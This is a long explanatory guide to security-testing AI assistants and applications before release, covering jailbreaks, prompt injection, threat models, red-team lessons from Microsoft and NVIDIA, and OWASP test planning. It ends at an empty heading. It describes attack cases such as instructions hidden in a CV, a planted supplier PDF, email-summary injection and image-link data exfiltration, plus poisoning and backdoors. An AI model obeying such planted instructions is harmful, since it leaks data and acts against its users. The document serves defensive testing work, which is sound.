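# Security testing of AI models, applications and guardrails before release

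## What is tested, and the terms needed to follow it

AI security testing means deliberately attacking an AI system, usually before its release, to find out what a real attacker could make it do. The testers may be company staff, hired specialists or a government institute, and they often automate some of the attacks. They usually test more than the model, because most people use AI through a product that combines a model with ordinary software and filters. A weakness can be in any of these parts or in how they connect.

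A company assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents includes a model, an application and guardrails. The model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. Here it is a large language model, which takes text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adds it to the end. The company probably either rents access to the model from a developer or runs one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced.

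The application is the product a company builds around the model. It includes the chat window, the login, the store of documents and the search over them, the standing instructions that shape the answers, and any tools the model can use, such as one that sends email. Engineers call the combination of model and document search retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines RAG as a model paired with a separate retrieval system, which finds relevant material and passes it to the model along with the question.

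Guardrails are controls outside the model that check inputs, outputs or actions and block, change or flag them. A guardrail can be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, a second language model or a permission check. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is not a guardrail, because it is part of the model. A line in the standing instructions telling the model to keep salaries confidential is not one either, because it works only if the model follows it.

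### One request, start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how many weeks of parental leave she gets. Some of what determines the answer happened earlier. Software copied files from the shared drive and the wiki, extracted their text, cut it into passages and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It stored the results in an index. The rest happens when she presses enter:

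1. The application checks who she is and passes her question to an input guardrail, which looks for signs of an attack.
2. The retriever searches the index and returns the handful of passages closest to her question. It should return only passages from documents she has permission to read.
3. The application assembles the prompt: its standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, the earlier conversation and the question, one after another.
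4. The model produces an answer from that text, or a request to use a tool.
5. An output guardrail checks the answer for things like personal data, and a permission check may stand between the model and the tool.
6. The application displays the answer, turning any links or formatting into something her browser can show.

The stages follow *AI security testing*, guidance from the OWASP AI Exchange. The Exchange is a project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security material. The guidance treats document intake, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output as separate layers, each with its own ways to fail. For instance, if the retriever returns a passage from the chief executive's contract, the system has already failed, even if the model does not use it.

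Most of the problems specific to language models begin at step 3, where the model receives the company's instructions, the documents and the employee's question as a single piece of text. NIST attributes many of the weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which lets an attacker put instructions where the application expects only data.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

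A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has prohibited. The attacker is the user who types it. For example, an employee who persuades the assistant to write malware has jailbroken its model, and this attack does not depend on the documents, search or login.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those the application's builder gave it. Direct injection comes from the user, who might, for example, type something that makes the assistant reveal its system prompt. Indirect injection arrives in a document, an email or a tool's output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat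 the line as an instruction, even though the candidate has never had access to the system. In the company assistant, the equivalent might be a supplier's PDF that somebody files on the shared drive. The planted text would stay in the index until an employee's question about that supplier retrieved it, and the attack would then harm that employee.

Willison (2024), the software developer who had named prompt injection two years earlier, objected that many people who wrote "prompt injection" meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by how the attack works. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is possible only when an application joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. An attacker can use both at once by injecting a jailbreak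 that overrides the system prompt.

Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* attributes several breaches in 2025 to confusion between the two. Promptfoo makes testing tools and has an interest in saying so, but the distinction matters in practice. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it to resist a jailbreak, but it can change which documents reach the model and what actions the model's output can trigger.

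OWASP uses the terms more loosely. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications counted jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the August 2026 edition applies the term to any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate user, so prompt injection can be accidental. Anyone comparing two sets of test results has to check which definition each tester used.

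That edition ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, based on practitioners' judgement. It would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but people who had overrated the threat would probably offer the same explanation, and the incident count can't show whether the threat is overrated.

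### Who is attacking, and with what

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, with what access, by what route and to what end. Without one, a claim that a system "resisted attack" has little meaning. NIST's taxonomy supplies a vocabulary for the access part, which fits the company assistant like this:

| Attacker's capability | Who might have it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any employee who can log in and type | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection |
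| Resource control | Anyone who can get a document into the shared drive, such as a supplier | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data control | Someone who plants text on websites that the model's developer collects | Poisoning, which alters the model's behaviour during training |
| Model control | Someone who can change the weights, such as the publisher of a tampered model | Hidden backdoors, removal of the model's refusals |

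Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the same interface as everyone else. Black-box attacks are more practical, but according to NIST, white-box attacks are still studied because they show how a system holds up against the worst case.

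According to NIST, an attacker may aim to disrupt the service, make it produce what the attacker wants, or extract private information. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to use the system's abilities for harm. An employee who wants salary data and a supplier that wants its bids to look good call for different threat models, even if both target the same assistant, and a test designed for one may not cover the route the other would take.

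### Conventional testing, and the part that is new

Companies tested software for security long before they had language models. In code analysis, a tool reads a program's source without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database query that includes whatever the user typed. In dynamic scanning, a tool sends malformed or hostile requests to the running application and checks the responses for signs of a flaw. In penetration testing, people try to break in as an intruder would, but with the owner's permission, often by chaining several small weaknesses together. The company assistant needs all three, because its login page and the software that opens uploaded PDFs can have the same flaws as those in any other application.

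The OWASP AI Exchange lists two other strategies alongside conventional security testing. Model performance validation checks the model against a test set of inputs and outputs that represent its intended behaviour. AI security testing simulates attacks to see whether the model withstands them. It is treated as separate work because models differ from ordinary code.

Performance validation is on the list of security tests because a change in the scores can reveal that somebody has poisoned the training data or altered the model. It can miss backdoors, though. According to NIST's glossary, an attacker who plants a backdoor wants a trigger that almost never occurs in normal use, so that the model's ordinary performance stays the same.

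The listed strategies also overlap. For agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions with tools, the AI Exchange recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional testing, because the server that offers the tools may have ordinary web flaws.

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. NIST defines it for AI as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse, often by adversarial methods. The AI Exchange counts AI security testing as one part of red teaming, which can also cover harms unrelated to security. Many people use "AI red teaming" for the whole field. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for open-ended adversarial probing by people, tools or both, in which testers decide what to try next based on what they have just seen. Running a fixed list of known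 attacks is AI security testing but not red teaming in this sense.

### What "before release" covers

Security testing before release covers at least three situations. A developer may test a new model that has no product around it yet, a company may test a product built on someone else's model, or an outside body may test either one.

They arise because, as NIST observes, different organisations often handle data collection, model training, deployment and application development in generative AI. A small number of general-purpose models support many applications, so a weakness in one model can affect a wide range of products. The developer can retrain the model but can't foresee every document store and email tool that customers will connect to it. The company behind the assistant controls the documents, permissions and guardrails but may know the model only through the interface it pays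 for, so neither party's test can replace the other's.

Outside testers include commercial firms and, in some countries, public institutes. One government body, the Japan AI Safety Institute, explains how to do the testing in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project publishes criteria that companies can use to judge commercial testers and their tools.

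A product is also, in effect, released again each time the company swaps in a newer model, rewrites the system prompt or connects another tool, because users then get a somewhat different system. The AI Exchange advises running the tests regularly, "at least before deployment", on the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the live product uses.

### How the field got its names

Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems well before chatbots. NIST dates early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups showed that altering a message could make a spam filter based on a simple linear classifier misjudge it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, working in separate groups, found an effective way to compute such alterations when the attacker can inspect the model. Szegedy's group showed that image classifiers built on deep neural networks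 were easy to manipulate, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice, and coined the term "adversarial examples". The wider study of such attacks became known as adversarial machine learning.

Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, making this kind of attack part of its own routine. The team has since tested more than 100 generative AI products. OWASP's "AI security and privacy guide" began in October 2022 and became the AI Exchange a year later, according to the Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. In January 2025, OWASP announced a separate *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide*, which covers problems ranging from weaknesses in the model to mistakes in connecting it to other systems (OWASP, 2025).

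Version 1 of the *AI Testing Guide* followed on 26 November. It sorts tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data (OWASP, 2025). OWASP deliberately left "security" out of the title because it considers security too narrow a goal. It aims for "trustworthiness", which also covers bias, invented facts and the gradual decline of a model's performance, none of which requires an attacker.

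Companies now also sell products under the label "AI security testing". Gartner, a market research firm, has a page called *AI Security Testing Reviews and Ratings* that defines the category as specialised assessments that uncover vulnerabilities in AI-enabled systems. The category includes automatically writing and running adversarial prompts, and scanning model repositories, software libraries and notebooks (documents in which data scientists keep code). The scanning is close to conventional code analysis. Gartner's definition also mentions bias, so it is broader than the AI Exchange's definition of the same term. The page lists 17 products and describes one of them as software for automated cryptocurrency trading. That may well be a cataloguing mistake, but a product's listing in the category does not guarantee that it does the kind of testing the name suggests.

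## How it differs from conventional application security testing

A conventional security tester could test the company assistant's login page and upload form with existing skills. Testing the model is harder because many of the tester's assumptions about flaws, tests and fixes no longer hold.

### What counts as a flaw

In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a mistake in an identifiable place. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft's AI red team found in a video-processing application built on generative AI. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could upload a crafted video file and make the server send requests into the internal network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. This well-known kind of flaw, called server-side request forgery, was unrelated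 to the model.

A jailbreak can't be traced to a specific fault in the code, as a conventional software flaw can. When an employee persuades an AI assistant to write malware, the code may be working as intended, and the model's weights are doing what training shaped them to do. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* concludes from this that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the worldwide catalogue of software flaws, should not normally list models. A CVE entry gives an ID to one weakness in one product so that users can find and fix it. An entry for "this model can be jailbroken" would apply to nearly every model and give users no patch to install. NVIDIA would file a flaw, if there is one, against the application that exposed the model without access control or output filtering. It allows a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned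 in training, because the backdoored weights are a specific file that users can track.

This position is convenient for NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, but it gives testers nowhere to record a jailbreak that no application control would have caught. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating an unfixable weakness of models as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Conventional security already keeps one list for kinds of weakness and another, the CVE list, for individual vulnerabilities.

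### Whether the same input gives the same result

A crafted request that makes an ordinary web server leak a file will usually work again, so developers can change the code, repeat the attack and see that the leak has stopped. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so an attack prompt that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tester who gets a single harmful answer does not know how often that prompt, or one like it, would produce the same result, or why it did. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* recommends repeated runs for AI testing in general, with risk reported as a probability, and calls this an enormous shift from the "found it, fix it" approach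 of penetration testing. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the success rate may also differ from one session to the next.

In 2024, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rejected this contrast in *AI Red Teaming*. They pointed to race conditions, which are faults that appear only when operations happen to run in the wrong order and are often hard to reproduce. One in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Spring and Bawa also cited a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing a byte or so of input could give an attacker control of the machine. The NGINX case is about sensitivity to small changes in input, which is a different problem from varying results for identical input. Race conditions are a fair parallel, but they are a small part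 of what a penetration tester deals with, and a programmer who finds the cause can remove the fault.

### Whether instructions can be separated from data

Many applications query their databases in SQL. Suppose a staff directory builds each query by inserting whatever name the user types into an SQL command. A user who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may return or alter every record. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats the name only as a value, so nothing the user types can become part of the command. A tester can read the code and check that every query works this way.

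Prompts have no built-in separation between instructions and data, since the model receives everything as one text. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark retrieved passages as data or screen them for attacks, but according to David C, all of these try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He prefers to compare it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged attacker tricks a privileged program into acting on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit what a fooled model can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

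NVIDIA uses SQL injection to make a different argument, that a model is no more at fault for receiving a hostile prompt than a database is when an application passes it a hostile query. That is a reasonable view of blame, and David C also wants controls outside the model. But he considers the comparison dangerous because developers can completely fix an application that is vulnerable to SQL injection, whereas they have no complete remedy for hostile prompts in an AI application.

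Even with that remedy, SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect layers of defence to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory flaw common in the early 2000s. They are more hopeful than David C, although they don't expect a cure either.

### How a tester knows that an attack worked

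Microsoft's testers could tell that the video attack had worked because the server's reply contained details of internal resources. Some attacks on AI systems leave equally clear evidence. If the assistant sends an email it shouldn't have, the mail server has a record. If the goal was to extract a particular phone number, a script can search the answer for it. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with a detection method where possible. For attacks that trigger actions, it considers checking for the action more effective than scanning what the model wrote.

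Other failures need judgement. In one of the AI Exchange's examples, a customer talks a car dealership's chatbot into quoting a price, and how bad that is depends partly on whether the quote is legally binding. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a public exercise at which a team of judges worked through a whole weekend to assess every report by hand. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but found them less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where it brought in experts.

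*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between harms that people dispute and harms that they agree on. People disagree about what counts as hate speech and how dangerous it is, but they agree that a system should never leak private information. Of the 104 research papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with agreed ones. It is much easier to judge whether the company assistant reveals a colleague's salary than whether it is offensive, so some of the difficulty of judging results came from what researchers had chosen to test.

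### What coverage means when users can type anything

A conventional tester can list the assistant's web pages, the fields on each page and the requests the server accepts, and then say which of them the scanner tried. Code analysis can go over every line. Flaws may remain, but there is a finite amount to check, whereas there is no limit to what an employee could type. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and a tester's list of prompts has the same limitation. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work as evidence that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out.

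Spring and Bawa reply that testers can't prove much about ordinary software either. They cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. But programmers can still prove things about a particular program. For example, parameterised queries let them rule out SQL injection for every possible input without trying any of them.

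Testers can count the routes into an AI system. The AI Exchange advises setting minimum coverage for agents and retrieval systems in advance and reporting anything untested as a finding. A report on the company assistant might record the scale at which testers planted documents on the wiki and the shared drive, and that they did not try scanned PDFs.

Knowing the model helps testers narrow their work. Microsoft's team considers it a waste of effort to test a small model with instructions in an encoding it cannot read. The team also tested its multilingual Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stages of training, which teach a model to refuse, had been in English only, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. It remained an open question whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

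Time limits can narrow the range of subjects testers cover. In exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, recruits from crowdworking sites and public events had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

### What a fix is when there is no line to patch

Engineers dealt with the FFmpeg flaw by installing a secure version and moving the library to an isolated environment without network access. When the flaw is in a model's learned behaviour, the developer can train the model further, and the company using it can add a guardrail or remove a permission. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful, but the weakness usually remains in some form. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, altered images that fool classifiers, which researchers have made little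 progress against in more than a decade.

It can be hard to tell whether a flaw has been fixed. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI. Sinha and colleagues write that OpenAI patched the vulnerability, while Feffer and colleagues write that OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and introduced terms of use that forbade it. Google later released models with the same weakness.

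Conventional security also has permanent problems. Spectre is a class of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. According to Sinha and colleagues, the industry blocks the specific attacks it knows about, makes others more expensive and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. Microsoft's team treats models similarly, aiming to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. For the Phi-3 models, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair. Conventional testers need these methods only occasionally, but model testers need them for most findings.

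### What carries over

Access control, secrets, dependencies, output handling and infrastructure need much the same tests in an AI application as in a conventional one. NVIDIA's AI red team has assessed dozens of AI-powered applications, and its three most significant findings all concern how developers built the application around the model.

Some applications run code that the model has written, for instance to draw a chart, without isolating it properly. An attacker may then be able to use prompt injection to run code on the company's server. NVIDIA recommends that the application match the model's answer to a fixed set of permitted functions, or run the code in a sandbox, an environment with no access to anything valuable.

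The team also keeps finding faulty permissions on the documents behind retrieval systems. Sometimes the original permissions were wrong, the software used an account with too much read access to copy the documents, or a change in permissions was slow to reach the index. An employee can then get answers from files she is not allowed to open. Too many people may also be able to add documents, which would let in a supplier's planted text.

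The remaining problem is how applications display answers. An injected instruction can make the model produce an image link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. The browser sends the data when it fetches the image. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this attack in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding the flaw in 2025.

Attackers can reach these old weaknesses in a new way. An experienced penetration tester would immediately see that running code without isolation is dangerous, but might not think to attack it through a wiki page.

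Bullwinkel and colleagues also list passwords and keys left in source code, outdated libraries and poor error handling. Model files can be a dependency problem too, because some file formats allow hidden code to run when software loads the model. To test access control, the AI Exchange recommends sending crafted tool requests to the permission check without going through the model.

A flaw in infrastructure can expose conversations even when the model works as intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the length of each token as it was sent. Only a more secure way of transmitting the data could prevent this attack.

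According to Forrester, infrastructure, programming interfaces and the systems that build and release software often go untested because of cost. One of its interviewees said of the full set of controls, "replace the word 'AI' with any software, and you would assess these controls". Forrester puts the price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full assessment, so a buyer on a small budget will be tempted to leave out the conventional tests.

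### Microsoft's operations and lessons

The 100-odd products that Microsoft's AI red team tested took it more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Some were models on their own and others were applications. The team concentrated on application security in 2021 and gave more and more attention to harmful content afterwards. It records each attack under a common scheme of who attacks, how, through what weakness and with what impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from the work:

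1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patient records can cause more harm than the same model helping with fiction.
2. Attackers rarely need advanced mathematics.
3. Red teaming is not the same as running a benchmark. A benchmark compares models on harms that people already know about, while red teamers can find new ones.
4. Automation lets a team cover more. Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, their own open-source tool, to generate attacks, send them and score the answers.
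5. People are still needed for specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures and a sense of how an answer might affect someone in distress.
6. Bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure, and ordinary users can run into them without attacking anything.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and introduce new ones.
8. The work is never complete, so the practical aim is to raise the cost of attack.

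Gradient-based attacks are prominent in academic research. In these attacks, software uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to an input will push the output towards what the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing, and most commercial products don't expose their weights. Microsoft's testers found that basic techniques often worked as well or better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when similar requests appeared in an image. In another operation, testers wrote prompt injections by hand, used them to discover an application's internal functions and eventually extracted private user data. Real attackers also seem to use basic techniques. An earlier study of 100 web pages that had evaded a phishing detector found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

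Several examples support the finding about simple techniques. The evidence that ordinary software flaws often matter most is weaker. Only one of the paper's five case studies, the FFmpeg one, involves such a flaw, and the paper doesn't count its findings by type. The paper does show that testing only the model can miss serious problems. NVIDIA's top three findings support the claim about software flaws more directly, but they too are one team's judgement, given without figures.

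### Whether this is a separate discipline

OWASP introduces its 2026 survey of red-teaming products by saying that traditional application security practices are "no longer sufficient" for generative AI and agents. Some researchers go further and want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. Sinha and colleagues disagree, and summarise these researchers' reasoning as a fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is changing fast.

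CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* reports that participants in a workshop on AI testing saw no established best practices, and says that language borrowed from cybersecurity and software testing adds to the ambiguity. Some experts cited in CSET's earlier *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean?* think attacking a model with prompts is closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity.

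Spring and Bawa, however, argue that AI testing belongs within the methods engineers have used to evaluate software for more than four decades. They accept that AI requires some adaptation, but see no differences "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cybersecurity red teaming. They point out that cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and that attackers take the easiest route whether or not it goes through a model.

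Their best evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning for or exploiting conventional weaknesses. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, and Microsoft's team, for one, tests for both AI and conventional weaknesses. Still, the gap is striking because the two kinds of team may be testing the same products.

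Neither side denies that a conventional scanner would miss the supplier's planted PDF, and they disagree mostly about how the field should be organised. Testing AI systems involves more than adding new test cases. Results vary, people dispute what counts as a failure, and there is no patch to apply, so testers also have to score and report their findings differently. But making AI security testing a separate discipline would make it easier for AI specialists to keep overlooking document permissions and code that runs without isolation. A company commissioning a test needs AI and conventional security specialists working from one plan.

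### "Security theater" and the narrowness complaint

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues described the way companies and policymakers were invoking red teaming as "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They examined six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only three published examples of what the testers had found, and one of these released its full set of 38,961 attacks. The fixes were often described too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

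A developer may have reduced a model's faults to a tolerable level before releasing it, so release after finding faults is not in itself theater. The stronger part of the charge is that nobody outside the company could check this. Feffer and colleagues had only public documents to go on, and they conceded that companies might be doing effective work in private. They also conceded that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to the use of a loosely defined practice to answer every regulatory concern.

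Three of those researchers later co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which amounts to a constructive reply. In it, Sinha and colleagues argue that AI testers should adopt cybersecurity's rules of engagement, an agreement made in advance about scope, permitted methods, disclosure and legal protection. OWASP has since published a red-teaming manual with an eight-phase method. Both help with the lack of structure but do less about secrecy, because a company can follow all eight phases without publishing anything.

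*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have made red teaming too narrow by reducing it to finding flaws in existing models. The practice grew out of Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century and developed into a way of challenging the assumptions behind a plan. The paper proposes starting when somebody first suggests a product, by asking whether it needs AI at all, and continuing through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the product is retired. Model testing would be one part of this process. For the company assistant, a red team might have asked, before anyone built the index, whether salary files belonged in it.

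Microsoft's testers address some of this by starting with the harm a product could do and often attacking the whole application, but they still mostly test things that other teams have designed. Majumdar and colleagues also want to draw on cybersecurity's experience, but concede that its methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. They don't report having tried their scheme. Asking questions about the design early could prevent some expensive mistakes, but it can't show how the finished assistant will respond to a hostile document, so someone still has to attack the assistant before employees start using it.

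## Planning a test and setting up the test environment

The test plan largely determines what the testers can find. The OWASP AI Exchange divides AI security testing into eight steps. The first four come before any attack: define the objectives and scope, understand the system, identify the threats, and develop attack scenarios. The testers then run the attacks, assess the risk, decide what to fix first, and retest the fixes.

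The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out in October, also has eight parts but divides the work differently. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft was open for comment. The two procedures line up roughly like this:

| AI Exchange step | Closest phase of the manual |
|---|---|
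| Define objectives and scope | Planning and scoping |
| Understand the AI system | Reconnaissance and fingerprinting |
| Identify potential threats | Surface mapping |
| Develop attack scenarios | Surface mapping |
| Test execution | Exploitation; persistence and escalation |
| Risk assessment | Post-exploitation and impact; evaluation and reporting |
| Prioritisation and mitigation | Post-engagement and remediation |
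| Validation of fixes | Post-engagement and remediation |

The manual devotes more space to the attack itself. In its persistence phase, testers check whether a compromise lasts beyond a single chat, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. The AI Exchange covers this only in its separate advice on agents.

They also differ in how testers learn about the system. In the manual's reconnaissance phase, testers gather information as an outsider would, for example by inferring the model's family from how it refuses requests. The AI Exchange calls for details of the model and its uses, which a company can hand over. Reconnaissance shows the company how much an attacker could discover, but a tester on a short contract may do better to ask the company and spend the time on attacks.

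### Objectives and inventory

Test objectives should be specific, because no test can establish whether the company assistant is secure in general. Objectives might be to find out whether an employee can get salary data she has no right to see, and whether a supplier's document can make the assistant send email. The AI Exchange recommends matching objectives to the organisation's compliance and risk requirements. It also recommends setting aside attacks whose success the company would accept, such as getting the assistant to write a rude limerick. Testers keep these attacks on file, because the company may become less tolerant once customers can use the product too.

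The testers then need a list of the system's parts and everything that can feed text into it. For the company assistant, the list covers the model version, the system prompt, the shared drive, the wiki, the software that indexes their files, and the email tool with the account it runs under. Outside testers won't know most of this, but Japan AISI's guide gives roles in the exercise to an expert on the AI system and to the manager responsible for developing and providing it.

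### The threat model, and Microsoft's scheme for writing it down

Once the inventory is done, the testers can set out who might attack which part, and why. Microsoft's AI red team uses a fixed set of fields for this. In its published example, a scammer targets a user whose assistant summarises their emails. The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to put a malicious link in its summary.

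| Field | What it records | The email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email-summarising assistant |
| Actor | The person whose behaviour the testers imitate | The scammer, who needs only the user's email address |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the method used at each, with the steps needed to repeat it | Getting the email into the inbox, then using indirect prompt injection to change the summary |
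| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model's difficulty in telling instructions from data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malware on the user's computer, depending on where the link leads |

The actor can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's testers also imitate such users, so the scheme can record cases where an assistant gives dangerous advice to someone who asked in good faith.

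It helps to separate a weakness from its impact because a company can often change one without the other. If the email application stops displaying links in summaries, the scammer's text may still steer the model, but the user will have no link to click. A report that recorded only "prompt injection succeeded" would be the same before and after that change.

Microsoft's team plans an operation by starting from the last field, impact, and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that harm. Testers who start from a list of techniques tend to find the ones that work, some of which may harm nobody. In the company assistant, working back from "an employee sees a colleague's salary" leads to faulty permissions in the index, an employee who persuades the assistant to reveal it, and a planted document. Testers who started from jailbreaks might never have considered the permissions. The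 method only covers harms that somebody has thought of, so a plan should also leave some time for open-ended probing.

Microsoft takes its tactics and techniques from MITRE ATLAS where it can. ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, and gives every technique an identifier. Two teams that test the same assistant a year apart can then tell whether they used the same techniques, and a security department can file the results alongside its other incidents.

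Testers can also use the ATLAS catalogue to check a threat model for gaps. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP's earlier red-teaming guide recommended ATLAS for threat modelling, and NeuralTrust describes testers turning a map of the system into a test plan by matching it against catalogues of known threats. ATLAS doesn't show which entries matter for a particular product, and it mostly contains attacks that people have already seen or demonstrated.

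### Scenarios, coverage and the conditions for failure

A scenario turns one threat from the threat model into something testers can run. For prompt injection, the AI Exchange suggests starting with a collection of known attacks, checking that it covers the main strategies, and then adapting it to the product, which it calls a creative process. A testing tool's stock list isn't adapted in this way, because its maker doesn't know what the particular product can do, such as send email.

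Each scenario also needs a way to detect success, and two of the AI Exchange's examples show how much the quality of detection can vary. In one, an attacker hides text in a support ticket to extract a password. The detector checks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside, a sequence that is hard to trigger by accident. In the other, the tester asks for a person's phone number and the detector checks for any series of digits, so it would also flag an answer that contains a date but no phone number.

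Before attacking, testers should confirm that the controls work in normal use. If the permission check on the email tool was never switched on, a successful attack reveals a setup mistake but doesn't test how well the check resists attack.

The coverage criteria set out which layers and input routes the testers will attack, how deeply they will test them and how many attacks they will run. For an agent, the layers are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and any messages between agents. The plan should list long conversations separately, because a model that resists an attack in a single message may fail over many turns.

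The plan also has to specify when testing stops. The AI Exchange bases this on the threat model in its procedure for testing evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs so that a model gets its task wrong. Testers keep searching for such inputs until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would. A bored employee might give up after twenty minutes, and a competitor's hired specialist after several days.

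Under the AI Exchange's rule, a test fails if the harm is too severe for the company to accept, given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers know the attacks, so anything a user can type counts as likely. For planted text, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker could find the route and insert the text unnoticed. A rare result can still be a failure if the harm is large enough. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the test may still pass if the response would limit the damage, but the company should check how quickly anyone answers such alerts.

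Although the AI Exchange puts the judgement of severity after the run, testers need a version of it much earlier, because it determines which attacks they drop and what the detectors look for. Writing it down in advance also makes it harder for a team with a launch date to decide later that a leak was tolerable. For the company assistant, the team might write that showing one real salary figure to the wrong employee is a failure, however many attempts it took.

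### What the tester's access does to the result

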